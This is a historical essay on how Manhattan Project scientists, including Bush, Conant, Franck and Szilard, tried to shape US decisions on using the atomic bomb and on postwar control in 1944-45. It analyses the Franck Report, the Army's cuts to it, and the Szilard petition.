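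Secrecy also hid the decision from the officials who had to plan postwar policy. After Roosevelt died, none of the responsible Americans had an authenticated text of the aide-mémoire, so Stimson had to ask the British for one before the Potsdam conference of July 1945. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the text, which a trusted officer had flown out, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

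### Bush and Conant write to Stimson

Bush found out about the Hyde Park talks by accident. Roosevelt called him to the White House on 22 September without saying why, and Bush found Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, in the room. Roosevelt talked about the postwar world for an hour and a half. He favoured complete interchange with the British, apparently to the point that the two countries would use the bomb jointly or not at all. Bush thought that getting so close to Britain without considering the rest of the world could lead to very bad relations with Russia. He could not say this in front of Cherwell, but he did say that scientists everywhere would publish freely on the subject after the war and that he hoped the Russians would take part.

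Bush, who ran American war science, thus had an hour and a half with the president and could not give his opinion on the main question. His *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) of 23 September shows a second constraint, partly of his own making. He wrote that he and Conant advised on technical matters and the project's wartime conduct, and that they "are not the normal advisers" on international relations. He had kept to this in 1943, when he helped negotiate the exchange of information with Britain. Churchill's draft contained political and postwar clauses, and Bush told Roosevelt expressly that he was not advising on those. He assumed the president would ask somebody else, but as far as he could tell, Roosevelt signed the resulting Quebec agreement without full advice on those clauses.

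In the same memorandum, Bush recorded that Roosevelt himself had asked whether to use the bomb on the Japanese at all, or only to threaten them with it after full-scale experiments in the United States. This was ten months before the Trinity test. Bush replied that the question needed very careful discussion but could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. The advice was sensible when no bomb existed, but Bush, who saw his job as technical, passed up the best chance anyone in the project had in 1944 to discuss alternatives to bombing a city.

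Bush was bolder about the postwar question. He decided that he and Conant should urge the president's normal advisers to advise him even if he didn't ask. They had written to Stimson about postwar control a few days earlier, and on 25 September Bush went to see him. According to a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush told Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash perhaps twenty years later. He said a secret race would be less likely if all countries exchanged their scientific results. He added that an international agreement to control the technology might also have some hope of success, and that the government should at least study it.

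Stimson agreed entirely that it should. He was very pessimistic about getting Roosevelt to concentrate on the subject for long enough and had no time to work it out himself, but he thought they should try, even if they only completed the record. Bush offered to draft a short statement with Conant, and Stimson gladly accepted.

In memoranda delivered on 30 September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant told Stimson that the American and British lead might last only three or four years, and that much more powerful hydrogen bombs might follow. They proposed publishing most of the science once the United States had demonstrated a bomb, and letting an international office inspect laboratories and plants in every country. Stimson put the choice between secrecy and international control to Roosevelt in March 1945, but Roosevelt died before deciding.

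Their work still had more effect than anyone else's. The Interim Committee that Stimson set up in May covered postwar policy, and both men sat on it. They had put their argument in writing to an official who had the authority to act and already trusted them. That trust depended partly on their staying within their role, so they were the least likely to question the project's purpose, even though they were best placed to do so.

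### Two papers from the Met Lab

The Met Lab's first attempt was a long report to its own director. Zay Jeffries, a General Electric metallurgist who advised the laboratory, suggested it to Compton in July 1944, and a committee under Jeffries that included Fermi and Franck finished it in November. They called it the "Prospectus on Nucleonics", a new word for nuclear science and its applications. Most of it dealt with research and industry, and the committee asked for continued support so that the United States would not fall behind. In a section on world affairs, the committee argued that the country could not make itself safe by building more bombs, which would at most let it retaliate after losing its own cities. The committee called for an international administration with the power to police atomic weapons.

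The project's leaders were interested in the part about research and had their own committee on the subject, under the physicist Richard Tolman. By Gosling's account, this committee recommended a peacetime version of Bush's wartime research office. The scientists heard nothing about the international part. When Szilard asked Compton about the project's future in spring 1945, Compton was also worried but had not been told what the government intended. The scientists had followed the rules in submitting their report, but it had gone to Compton, who had no authority over foreign policy and did not know who was working on that policy.

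Franck's memorandum of April 1945 was more personal. As a young man he had volunteered for the German army and served in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* recounts that his friend Bohr criticised him harshly for it and that Franck came to regret it deeply. In the memorandum he objected that statesmen were planning the peace without knowing about the bomb, while the scientists who did know had sworn not to warn them. He wrote that the secrecy rules would become intolerable if they set "our conscience as citizens and human beings" against loyalty to the oath (quoted in Garisto 2021, *December 1945*).

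This was the closest Franck came to a threat, and he did not say that anyone would break the oath. Compton took him to Washington to give the memorandum to Henry Wallace, who already knew about the bomb because he had served on the Top Policy Group as vice president. But Wallace was now secretary of commerce and had no part in atomic policy, and the meeting had no known result.

### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

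Szilard, who later wanted to slow things down, urged Bush in a letter of January 1944 to speed up work on the bomb, according to a short official biography. He argued that the public would not understand the destructive power of atomic weapons, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless somebody used them in that war. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) complained that the administrators' attitude to scientists had crippled the work from the start and had presumably lost the country its lead.

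A year later, with Germany close to defeat, Szilard began to ask what the bomb was for. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt warning that the United States might set off an arms race with Russia. He suggested delaying the bomb's use, asked for a system of international control, and proposed a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could express their views. Einstein again supplied a letter of introduction, although Szilard could tell him only that there was trouble ahead. Szilard arranged to see Eleanor Roosevelt on 8 May, since she had passed on messages from the project before. He then showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside channels, but Compton said he hoped the president would read it. By Szilard's account, he learned minutes later that Roosevelt had died.

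Szilard knew plenty of people who could have reached Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Truman. Truman had begun in politics in Kansas City, and Szilard expected a project so large to include somebody from there. Three days later he had an appointment. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the memorandum and sent him on to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard, Urey and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director, met Byrnes there on 28 May.

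They did not know why the president had chosen Byrnes. Szilard guessed that Byrnes might run the uranium work after the war. In fact, Byrnes was already Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, whose next meeting was three days away.

Szilard told Byrnes that using the bomb on Japan might soon make Russia an atomic power. Byrnes answered that, according to General Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard replied that the Russians had access to rich ore in Czechoslovakia, and that their own territory almost certainly contained ore too poor for making radium but good enough for atomic energy. He also thought the government should not reveal the bomb, even by testing it, until it had a postwar policy. Byrnes said that the country had spent two billion dollars, and that Congress would not pay for more research without seeing results. He expected Russia to be easier to manage if American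 military power impressed it, and added that Szilard would surely not want Russian troops to stay in Hungary. Szilard was more worried that an arms race might destroy both countries, and he left deeply depressed.

Einstein's letter and the memorandum survive, but this dialogue comes from Szilard's memory. Byrnes confirmed the visit in his memoirs and wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking had made a bad impression. Szilard was not exact about details. He remembered fifty-three signatures on the first version of his later petition, but the editors of his recollections counted fifty-nine. His general account of the conversation is believable, partly because he admitted that Byrnes had a point. Looking back, he thought keeping the bomb secret would have achieved nothing, because governments make policy only under pressure.

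Szilard was right about the ore. Ord notes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium by the end of the war, but that low-grade ore was too common for this advantage to last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Byrnes had relied on Groves, and Szilard could not show Byrnes any official estimate that contradicted Groves.

Bush had given Stimson much the same warning about Russia eight months earlier, and Stimson had taken it seriously. Szilard didn't know this and had decided Bush wasn't worth approaching. If the rules had let the two of them discuss it, Szilard could have told Byrnes that two members of the Interim Committee shared his fear of a secret race. That might not have changed Byrnes's mind, but he would have found it harder to dismiss the warning as one difficult scientist's worry.

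On his way home, Szilard stopped in Washington to see Oppenheimer, who was there for the Interim Committee's meeting. Oppenheimer thought it important to tell the Russians about the bomb before using it on Japanese cities, and asked Szilard if he didn't think they would then understand. "They'll understand it only too well," Szilard answered.

In Chicago, Szilard found the laboratory in an uproar. Groves had summoned Bartky and complained that Szilard had seriously breached security by giving a secret paper to Byrnes, who had no idea how to keep such things safe. The White House had arranged the visit, and Groves had evidently briefed Byrnes separately. To calm things down, Compton gave the discussion official standing by appointing a committee under Franck to examine whether and how the government should use the bomb.

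## The Franck Report's argument

Franck's committee had about a week to write its report. On 2 June 1945, Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff about the Interim Committee, and Gosling traces the burst of activity in Chicago to that briefing. Franck convened his group on 4 June, and they finished on 11 June. They wrote the report for the Interim Committee, which had already advised using the bomb on Japan without warning. It isn't clear how much Compton had told them about that advice.

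### Who wrote it

The seven members were Franck, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Franck led the laboratory's chemists and had serious reservations about using the bomb. According to the historian Andrew Rotter, he had raised the subject with Compton as early as 1942.

Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist, did most of the writing. He had worked under Franck at Göttingen before the Nazis took power and joined him in Chicago in 1944 (Nuclear Museum). Franck was not at ease writing in English and gave him a page of notes. The early drafts dealt almost entirely with postwar control of atomic energy, until Szilard read them and pressed for a section on a demonstration. Rabinowitch later wrote that the emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan, which made the report famous, "was due to James Franck and Leo Szilard". Drafts and contributors'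 notes survive in Franck's papers at the University of Chicago. Alice Kimball Smith, an early historian of the scientists' movement, labelled the loose handwritten sheets with their writers' names (Eilbert, 2025, *Nucleonics*).

The committee submitted sixteen pages, stamped secret. The Army made cuts before the report was published in 1946, and most people have read that version. Gene Dannen has transcribed the original, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), from a copy in the National Archives. In it, the seven men said they had no authority on national or international policy. They wrote as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about.

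### Why the country could not protect itself alone

The committee first considered how the United States might protect itself without other countries' cooperation. One way was to keep the discoveries secret, but the committee thought this would work for a few years at most, because the basic facts of fission were common knowledge. British scientists knew as much of the basic science as the Americans did, and the French would catch up quickly. Russian physicists had understood the implications by 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps. Peace would make secrecy harder still, since the project's scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems.

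The committee was no more hopeful about controlling uranium ore, for the reasons Szilard had given Byrnes two weeks earlier. It added that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, probably had a good deal of uranium.

Franck and colleagues also argued that building more bombs than anyone else would not protect the United States from a surprise attack. Its industrial strength would give it only "a larger number of bigger and better atomic bombs". They thought that no other kind of warfare favoured the attacker so heavily. An enemy could hide bombs in every major American city and set them off together. A rival that feared American superiority might even be tempted to strike first. The United States would then have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were spread over a huge area.

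That left two kinds of protection. Americans could disperse their industries and the populations of their big cities so widely that no attack would be worth making, though the committee admitted this dispersal would be staggeringly difficult. Or governments could agree not to build the weapons.

### How the first use would affect an agreement

The committee expected other countries to want an agreement. Britain and France, with their crowded cities, would be in a hopeless position in a nuclear war. Russia might survive one, but its leaders would still dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. The committee concluded that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent one.

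The Franck Report argued that if the United States secretly built a weapon of mass destruction and suddenly released it on a city, other governments would hardly believe its proposal to abolish such weapons. Russia, neutral countries and even allies would be shocked. The committee thought the military gain would be small compared with this loss of trust, because the first bombs would be weak and inefficient and ordinary bombing would already have burned most of Japan's major cities.

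So the committee proposed to reveal the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the alliance fighting the Axis. The United States could tell them that it had such a weapon but had not used it, and that it was ready to renounce it and help work out a system of supervision. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that this demonstration was for the Allies and meant to prepare the way for postwar arms control. Later discussion, beginning with the Scientific Panel's reply, mostly assumed that the audience would be the Japanese government.

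The committee wrote that no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures, and that any agreement needed real inspection. The simplest system would ration uranium ore, with resident agents of an international board watching the mines, so that no country had enough for large-scale isotope separation. This would also rule out atomic power. A more ambitious system would permit unlimited production but account for every pound of uranium mined. Either system would require governments to give up some sovereignty and to trust each other enough to admit inspectors, after which the agreement would rely on inspection.

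### If agreement was hopeless

Many officials would have doubted that Russia wanted an agreement, so the committee also considered what to do if there was no prospect of international control. It thought using the bomb early made even less sense in that case, because a race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and a country that could not avoid a race should start it as late as possible, with the longest lead it could get.

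The Franck Report suggested that the United States say nothing about the bomb until it had a substantial stockpile. The first stage of production, which had taken about three years, relied on separating the scarce uranium-235 or using it to make plutonium. The second stage would turn the much more common isotopes of uranium and thorium into bomb material, and might yield such a stockpile in five or six years. Until then, other countries would enter the race reluctantly and on guesswork, without knowing that a bomb worked.

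On this assumption, a demonstration was also a mistake, because it would reveal the same information as an attack. Szilard had given Byrnes much the same advice.

The Franck Report made an exception if Congress would not fund further work without seeing a result. Waiting might then be worse than a demonstration, because leaks could start an arms race anyway while American research stalled. Continued secret work might also make other countries more suspicious. The committee therefore gave different advice depending on how likely an agreement was and whether secret funding would last, but it never recommended bombing a city without warning.

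The two halves of the argument are in tension, because secrecy fails within a few years in the first, but the country relies on it for five or six in the second. The committee could answer that these were different secrets. Foreign physicists could work out the science, but their governments might not spend billions until they knew that a bomb worked. The distinction is reasonable, although six years was a long time to expect it to hold. An official unsure about Russia would have learned from the report what not to do, but not whether to show the bomb to the world or hide it.

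### Strategy and morality

The Franck Report makes its case for delay "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", and it weighs American lives saved now against American lives saved later. This reasoning is much colder than the report's reputation as a moral protest suggests. Eilbert suggests that the archive may encourage that reputation, because Franck's professional and personal papers are mixed together, which leads people to read his committee's work as a matter of private conscience.

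The committee did not rule out bombing Japan either. After the demonstration, the United States could use the weapon if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or at least evacuate a region. Consulting other countries would also let them share responsibility for the decision. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the arguments "tactical, not ethical" and complains that officials misdescribed them. Compton wrote in his covering note that the committee wanted a firm international agreement to outlaw any use of the bombs in war, but he left out the conditions for using them. Harrison later told Stimson that the scientists opposed using the bomb against any enemy country at that time.

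Kirstein is right about the text, but Harrison's summary was fairly close in practice. Getting dozens of governments and the American public to approve an atomic attack would have taken months, and might have been impossible. "Tactical" is also the wrong word for an argument about the next twenty years of foreign policy. The committee had moral feelings about the bomb, which it called an "indiscriminate method of wholesale destruction of civilian life", but it put them in a discussion of what the public would accept. It apparently judged that Stimson's advisers would take strategic arguments more seriously than moral ones. The committee did not suggest softening the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, as Kirstein notes, though that option might have mattered to those advisers.

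### Checking the numbers

The committee expected that in ten years a bomb might contain 20 kilograms of active material, detonate at 6 per cent efficiency, and equal 20,000 tons of TNT. Efficiency here means the share of the material that fissions, which would be 1.2 kilograms. That much uranium-235 contains about 3 × 10²⁴ atoms, and each releases 200 million electron volts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, when it fissions. The total is about 9.8 × 10¹³ joules, or roughly 23,000 tons of TNT at 4.2 × 10⁹ joules per ton. About a tenth of the energy escapes or comes out too late to add to the explosion, which leaves close to 21,000 tons, so the committee's physics was right.

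Franck's committee got the date wrong, predicting for 1955 a bomb that the Army would have within two months. In April, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT initially, and perhaps 100,000 tons eventually. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, puts the Hiroshima bomb's yield at about 15,000 tons. By the same arithmetic, less than a kilogram of its uranium fissioned. The committee had probably not seen the Los Alamos estimates, since compartmentalization kept them from Chicago. The mistake weakened the committee's claim that the first bombs would be too small to affect Japan's will to fight.

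The Franck Report also estimated the damage from a surprise attack. One 20,000-ton bomb would destroy about 3 square miles of a city, later bombs more than 10, and a country that could spare 10 tons of "atomic explosives" could destroy 500 square miles or more. The last estimate holds if "atomic explosives" means the active material alone, since ten tons would fill nearly 500 bombs at 20 kilograms each, enough to destroy well over 1,000 square miles. If it meant complete bombs weighing just under a ton each, ten of them would destroy only about 100 square miles. The original also gives the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the true figure. This error does not affect the case for dispersal, because 500 square miles is a tiny part of either area.

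The committee's most important and most accurate forecast was about rivals. It thought other countries might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had made a similar guess in 1944, so the forecast was not unique to Chicago, but it was much better than Byrnes's belief that Russia had no uranium. Spies helped the Soviet project, so the date does not show how long Russian scientists would have needed on their own. The committee did worse on thorium, which never became an important bomb material.

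### Objections and replies

Later events weakened the Franck Report's case against relying on a large stockpile. The report assumed that a country hit by surprise could not retaliate effectively enough for the threat to deter anyone. Both superpowers later built forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, and neither attacked the other. Agreement and dispersal were therefore not the only options, although nobody had such forces in 1945, and a strategy that depends on threatening cities for decades is still dangerous.

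The other doubtful premise concerns trust. Stalin might have refused inspectors however the Americans had revealed the bomb. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who sympathise with the committee, think his paranoia might have prevented an agreement even if the Americans had combined a demonstration with an offer of international control. But the committee did not need to be certain. If the attack reduced the chance of an agreement even somewhat, that harm had to be weighed against the attack's military benefits. A harder question is whether building trust required a demonstration at all. Compton and colleagues on the Scientific Panel wanted to tell Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, which would have been easier and quicker.

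Most of the practical objections concerned a demonstration for Japan. According to the history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, people at the Interim Committee's 31 May meeting worried that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane, or that they might move American prisoners into the area. Stimson (1947) added in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the New Mexico test could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode at the right height. He thought nothing would have hurt the effort to obtain a surrender more than a warning followed by a dud.

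These were good reasons not to announce a target in Japan, but they have much less force against what Franck's committee proposed. The Americans could have fired a bomb on a barren island from a tower, as they had in New Mexico, with no aircraft to lose and no prisoners nearby. A failure in front of the Allies would have been embarrassing but would not have encouraged Japan in the same way. Stimson also said that there were no bombs to waste. That was true in early August, but another plutonium bomb would have been ready later in the month and the invasion was not due until November, so a demonstration would have meant a delay of weeks.

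Japan's leaders might have ignored a demonstration even if it had worked. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, wide enough to spare the shore. The fireball would have peaked in brightness after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of its peak by 8 seconds. Few officials would have seen it, and the explosion would have left nothing to inspect. Von Hippel and Yoshida prefer a forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo, where the bomb would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres across. They think such a demonstration could possibly have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities.

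Von Hippel and Yoshida's own evidence gives some reason to doubt that a demonstration would have persuaded Japan's leaders. After Hiroshima, the military leaders reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion might have come from a conventional bomb, and advised the public that white cloth would protect them from the flash. They could have played down the burning of a forest in the same way. On the other hand, von Hippel and Yoshida share the view of many historians that the Soviet attack in Manchuria did more than the bombs to bring about the surrender. If so, trying a demonstration would have risked less, because the bombing it would have replaced was less decisive than people believed.

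Compton made two objections in his covering note, which the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes. The first was that the committee had not mentioned that using the bomb would probably save many lives on net. The report did mention American lives, but its most serious gap is that it never estimated how many people would die because of a delay and did not address the people dying each week in the war across Asia. Compton's second objection was that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would bring.

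Von Hippel and Yoshida concede that a demonstration might not have created as strong a taboo as Hiroshima did. The committee's favourite comparison, with poison gas, supports Compton's argument. The committee pointed out that the United States had not used its large stocks of gas, and that polls showed Americans would oppose using it even to shorten the war with Japan. But people had turned against gas after seeing what it did in the First World War, in which Franck had served with a gas unit. So the comparison shows only that a public can reject an effective weapon after seeing its victims.

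Soviet spying was the strongest objection to keeping the bomb secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was giving the Soviet Union details of the plutonium design, so secrecy would mainly have kept the American public and friendly governments uninformed. The committee knew nothing about Fuchs but had allowed for leaks. Its advice could also have worked despite some spying, because it aimed to delay a rival's decision to spend heavily. Stalin had known about the American project for years but turned the Soviet one into a crash program only after Hiroshima. Still, his agents would have told him about a successful test, and a delay of five or six years was too much to expect.

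### What the Army cut

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, links the request to the Chicago scientists' campaign for the McMahon bill and civilian control. The officer who forwarded the request noted that most of the information was already public. He believed the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell.

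On 5 February the Army gave Rabinowitch a list of eight changes. Some had a technical motive. The Army removed references to thorium, which Groves was secretly trying to buy up around the world, and changed "a million times more destructive" than the rocket bomb to "a thousand times", probably because readers might have inferred the hydrogen bomb from the larger figure. Wellerstein can find no technical motive for the others. The Army cut the sentence on the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the weapon, and another warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. It also removed the closing plea to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy, and changed the committee's advice not to leave the decision "to military tacticians alone" so that it referred only to military tactics.

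For decades, historians could not read one sentence of the Franck Report because somebody had crossed it out in ink and typed over it. It followed the explanation that fear of Germany had driven the scientists to build the bomb. Wellerstein found an original in the National Archives in 2014 and made out most of the words. In the sentence, the committee feared that an early, unannounced attack might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not completely sure of "nascent". The sentence held no technical secret, and it was the closest the seven men came to a moral accusation.

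The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped to found, published the report on 1 May 1946. *The "Franck Report"* (Franck, Hughes, Szilard and colleagues), as printed there, also differs from the original in ways not on the Army's list. It lists Thorfin Hogness as a signatory in place of Stearns. It omits the figures of 20 kilograms and 6 per cent, and treats the 20,000-ton bomb as already possible, where the original forecast it for ten years ahead. It drops the passage on waiting five or six years and adds one conceding that other nations might already know something of the American work. In the original, the United States would tell the world it was ready to renounce the bomb, but the printed version adds the condition that other nations join it and accept effective controls.

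Wellerstein could not establish who made these further changes, and some may come from a different draft. The changes suited the politics of spring 1946, when the bombing of Hiroshima had made the question of a demonstration moot and the scientists needed to persuade senators that they had been realistic about the bomb from the start.

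## The attempt to affect the use of the bomb in June and July 1945

Franck's committee finished its report on 11 June 1945, ten days after the Interim Committee agreed on its advice about using the bomb. Over the next seven weeks, the dissenting scientists put their case through the Scientific Panel and then in a petition to Truman, and their laboratory's managers polled the staff. A member of the Interim Committee also dissented on his own, but none of this changed the plan.

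### The advice of 31 May and 1 June

The Interim Committee met for most of 31 May with its four scientific advisers. Its agenda included secrecy, relations with the Soviet Union and the problem of "undesirable scientists". Gosling writes that a demonstration came up only over lunch, when Lawrence suggested that it might persuade the Japanese to surrender. The others raised practical objections about duds and prisoners, and thought the bomb would lose its shock value after a demonstration. The notes show a break from 1.15 to 2.15, so the discussion lasted an hour at most.

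Oppenheimer told the meeting that an atomic explosion would look tremendous, with a brilliant glow rising 10,000 to 20,000 feet. The members wanted the greatest psychological effect, and agreed that the best target was a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. According to Burr, the historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the workers' families would be in the houses.

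The next day Byrnes, who had heard Szilard's objections four days earlier, proposed the committee's formal advice. According to the log quoted in Wikipedia's *Interim Committee*, the members left the final choice of target to the military, but advised using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without warning. On 6 June Stimson discussed the bomb with Truman and said he was uneasy about the bombing of whole Japanese cities, partly because it hurt America's reputation and partly because it might leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb.

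Compton's briefing in Chicago followed on 2 June, so Franck's group spent its week on a question that the committee had already answered.

### The panel's reply

Compton sent the sixteen-page Franck Report to Stimson on 12 June, with a covering note that urged him to study it but also set out Compton's own objections. The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Von Hippel and Yoshida write that he responded by asking the Scientific Panel for its view, but this does not prove that he had read it. Harrison summarised the report's main arguments for him on 26 June, but by then the Interim Committee had already reconsidered and confirmed its advice.

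No evidence shows that Truman read the report or a summary of it. *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020) suggests that the bombings might have been prevented if his administration had heeded the seven scientists, but their advice apparently never reached him. Rabinowitch later described feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists, who could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction.

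The panel answered on 16 June. In *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the four physicists said the first use of the bomb should improve international relations and help save American lives. They wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China beforehand that it might have atomic weapons ready during the war, and to invite their suggestions for cooperation.

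The panel reported that its colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them in the war would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. They also thought this would improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel felt closer to the second group. It could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

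The panel judged a demonstration only by whether it would make Japan surrender. Franck's committee had designed its proposed demonstration for the Allies, so it was bound to do badly by that standard.

The four physicists ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems, but they had given a military judgement in the paragraph before. They could have described what an explosion would look like and what evidence it would leave, and let Stimson decide whether that might persuade the Japanese to surrender. Instead he received a conclusion from four eminent physicists, one of whom had proposed a demonstration sixteen days earlier. Stimson quoted the conclusion in his 1947 article defending the bombings.

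On 21 June the Interim Committee again recommended an attack at the earliest opportunity and without warning. The "dual target" was to be a military installation or war plant near "homes or other buildings most susceptible to damage", as worded in Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House*. Following part of the panel's first recommendation, the committee also advised Truman to tell Stalin about the project at the coming Allied conference. Harrison noted that many scientists wanted this, including some who did not support the Franck Report. This was the closest the scientists came to success, but it achieved little. At Potsdam Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

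### Bard's dissent

Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, had sat on the committee when it agreed to attack without warning. On 27 June he wrote a memorandum asking the government to give Japan a preliminary warning, so that the United States would keep its position as a "great humanitarian nation". Harrison sent this to Stimson the next day. Bard asked for much less than Franck's group had. He did not propose a demonstration, and the government could have warned Japan without delaying the attack by more than a few days.

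Accounts differ on how far Bard took his dissent. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, quotes the historian Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote in 1958 that Bard resigned on 1 July and met Truman. According to Smith, Bard told Truman that the Navy had already bottled up Japan and that an invasion would be unnecessary, and Truman assured him that he had considered the question carefully. Burr notes that Bard later denied meeting Truman, and that the White House appointment logs support the denial. The memorandum is therefore the only firm evidence of what Bard did.

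Other senior officials had doubts. On 29 May General Marshall spoke to John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, about the "opprobrium" that might follow if the United States used such force without proper thought. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015) calls Marshall the only high-level official whose doubts about using the bomb on cities are on record from before Hiroshima. McCloy later recalled suggesting to Truman on 18 June that the United States let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, reveal the bomb. He said Byrnes blocked the idea. The meeting's minutes do not record the exchange, and in another account McCloy started the discussion by asking why they should not use the bomb.

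The Chicago scientists knew nothing about these conversations. They thought they were arguing with a united government, but at least three officials with access to Stimson had considered something short of a surprise attack on a city.

### Two versions of a petition

By early July Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing. The Army had suddenly forbidden telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, so he guessed that a test was close. He decided that scientists should at least put their moral opposition on record.

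Szilard dated the first version of his petition 3 July. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He wrote that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He allowed that the United States might reconsider whether to use them if it published its terms and Japan still refused to surrender. But he closed by asking Truman, without that condition, to rule that the country would not use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed.

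Szilard then rewrote the petition to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, omitted the passages on ruthlessness and German bombing. He added that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint", and that violating this obligation would make it harder to bring the new forces under control. The signers now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

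Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the weaker request, eleven more than had signed the stronger one. Other counts are slightly lower. The signers ranged from research assistants to senior scientists such as Eugene Wigner and Walter Bartky, and many were biologists or chemists. Bartky had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes. Only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed from the seven-member Franck committee, which had written the most important protest of the summer.

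The change also brought the petition close to what the government already intended. Stimson outlined peace terms for Japan to Truman on 2 July, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, a chapter of an official history. The Allies published terms in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. The declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or promise that Japan could keep its emperor, so Szilard could have called it too vague. But an official who wanted to bomb Japan could have answered that the petition's main condition had been met.

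### How the petition travelled

On 4 July Szilard sent the first version of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small. He noted that many Americans blamed individual Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, though protest would have put their lives and liberty at risk. He wrote that the project's scientists ran no such risk and would at worst displease some of the people in charge.

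That same day Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard. In *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (Groves, 1945), he asked Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell about a 1943 conversation with Szilard, and complained that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security. Cherwell replied that he was sorry to hear Szilard had been indiscreet.

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the Army stopped it on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb was nearly ready. The journalist Peter Wyden later counted 88 signatures from Oak Ridge, but Gest, who had signed there, checked the sheets in the National Archives and found 67.

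Nobody circulated Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Wyden wrote that Oppenheimer forbade it, while Gest concludes that he only talked Edward Teller out of passing it round. Long afterwards, Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had said scientists had no business meddling in such political pressure, and that he, Teller, was ashamed of having listened. He gave Szilard different reasons at the time, writing in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945) that he had decided to do nothing because no amount of "protesting or fiddling with politics" would save their souls. The historian Martin Sherwin doubts that Teller ever disagreed with Oppenheimer about this, and the letter partly supports him. Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice on the bomb's use less than three weeks before the letter, so he evidently accepted scientists giving political advice if officials had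 asked for it.

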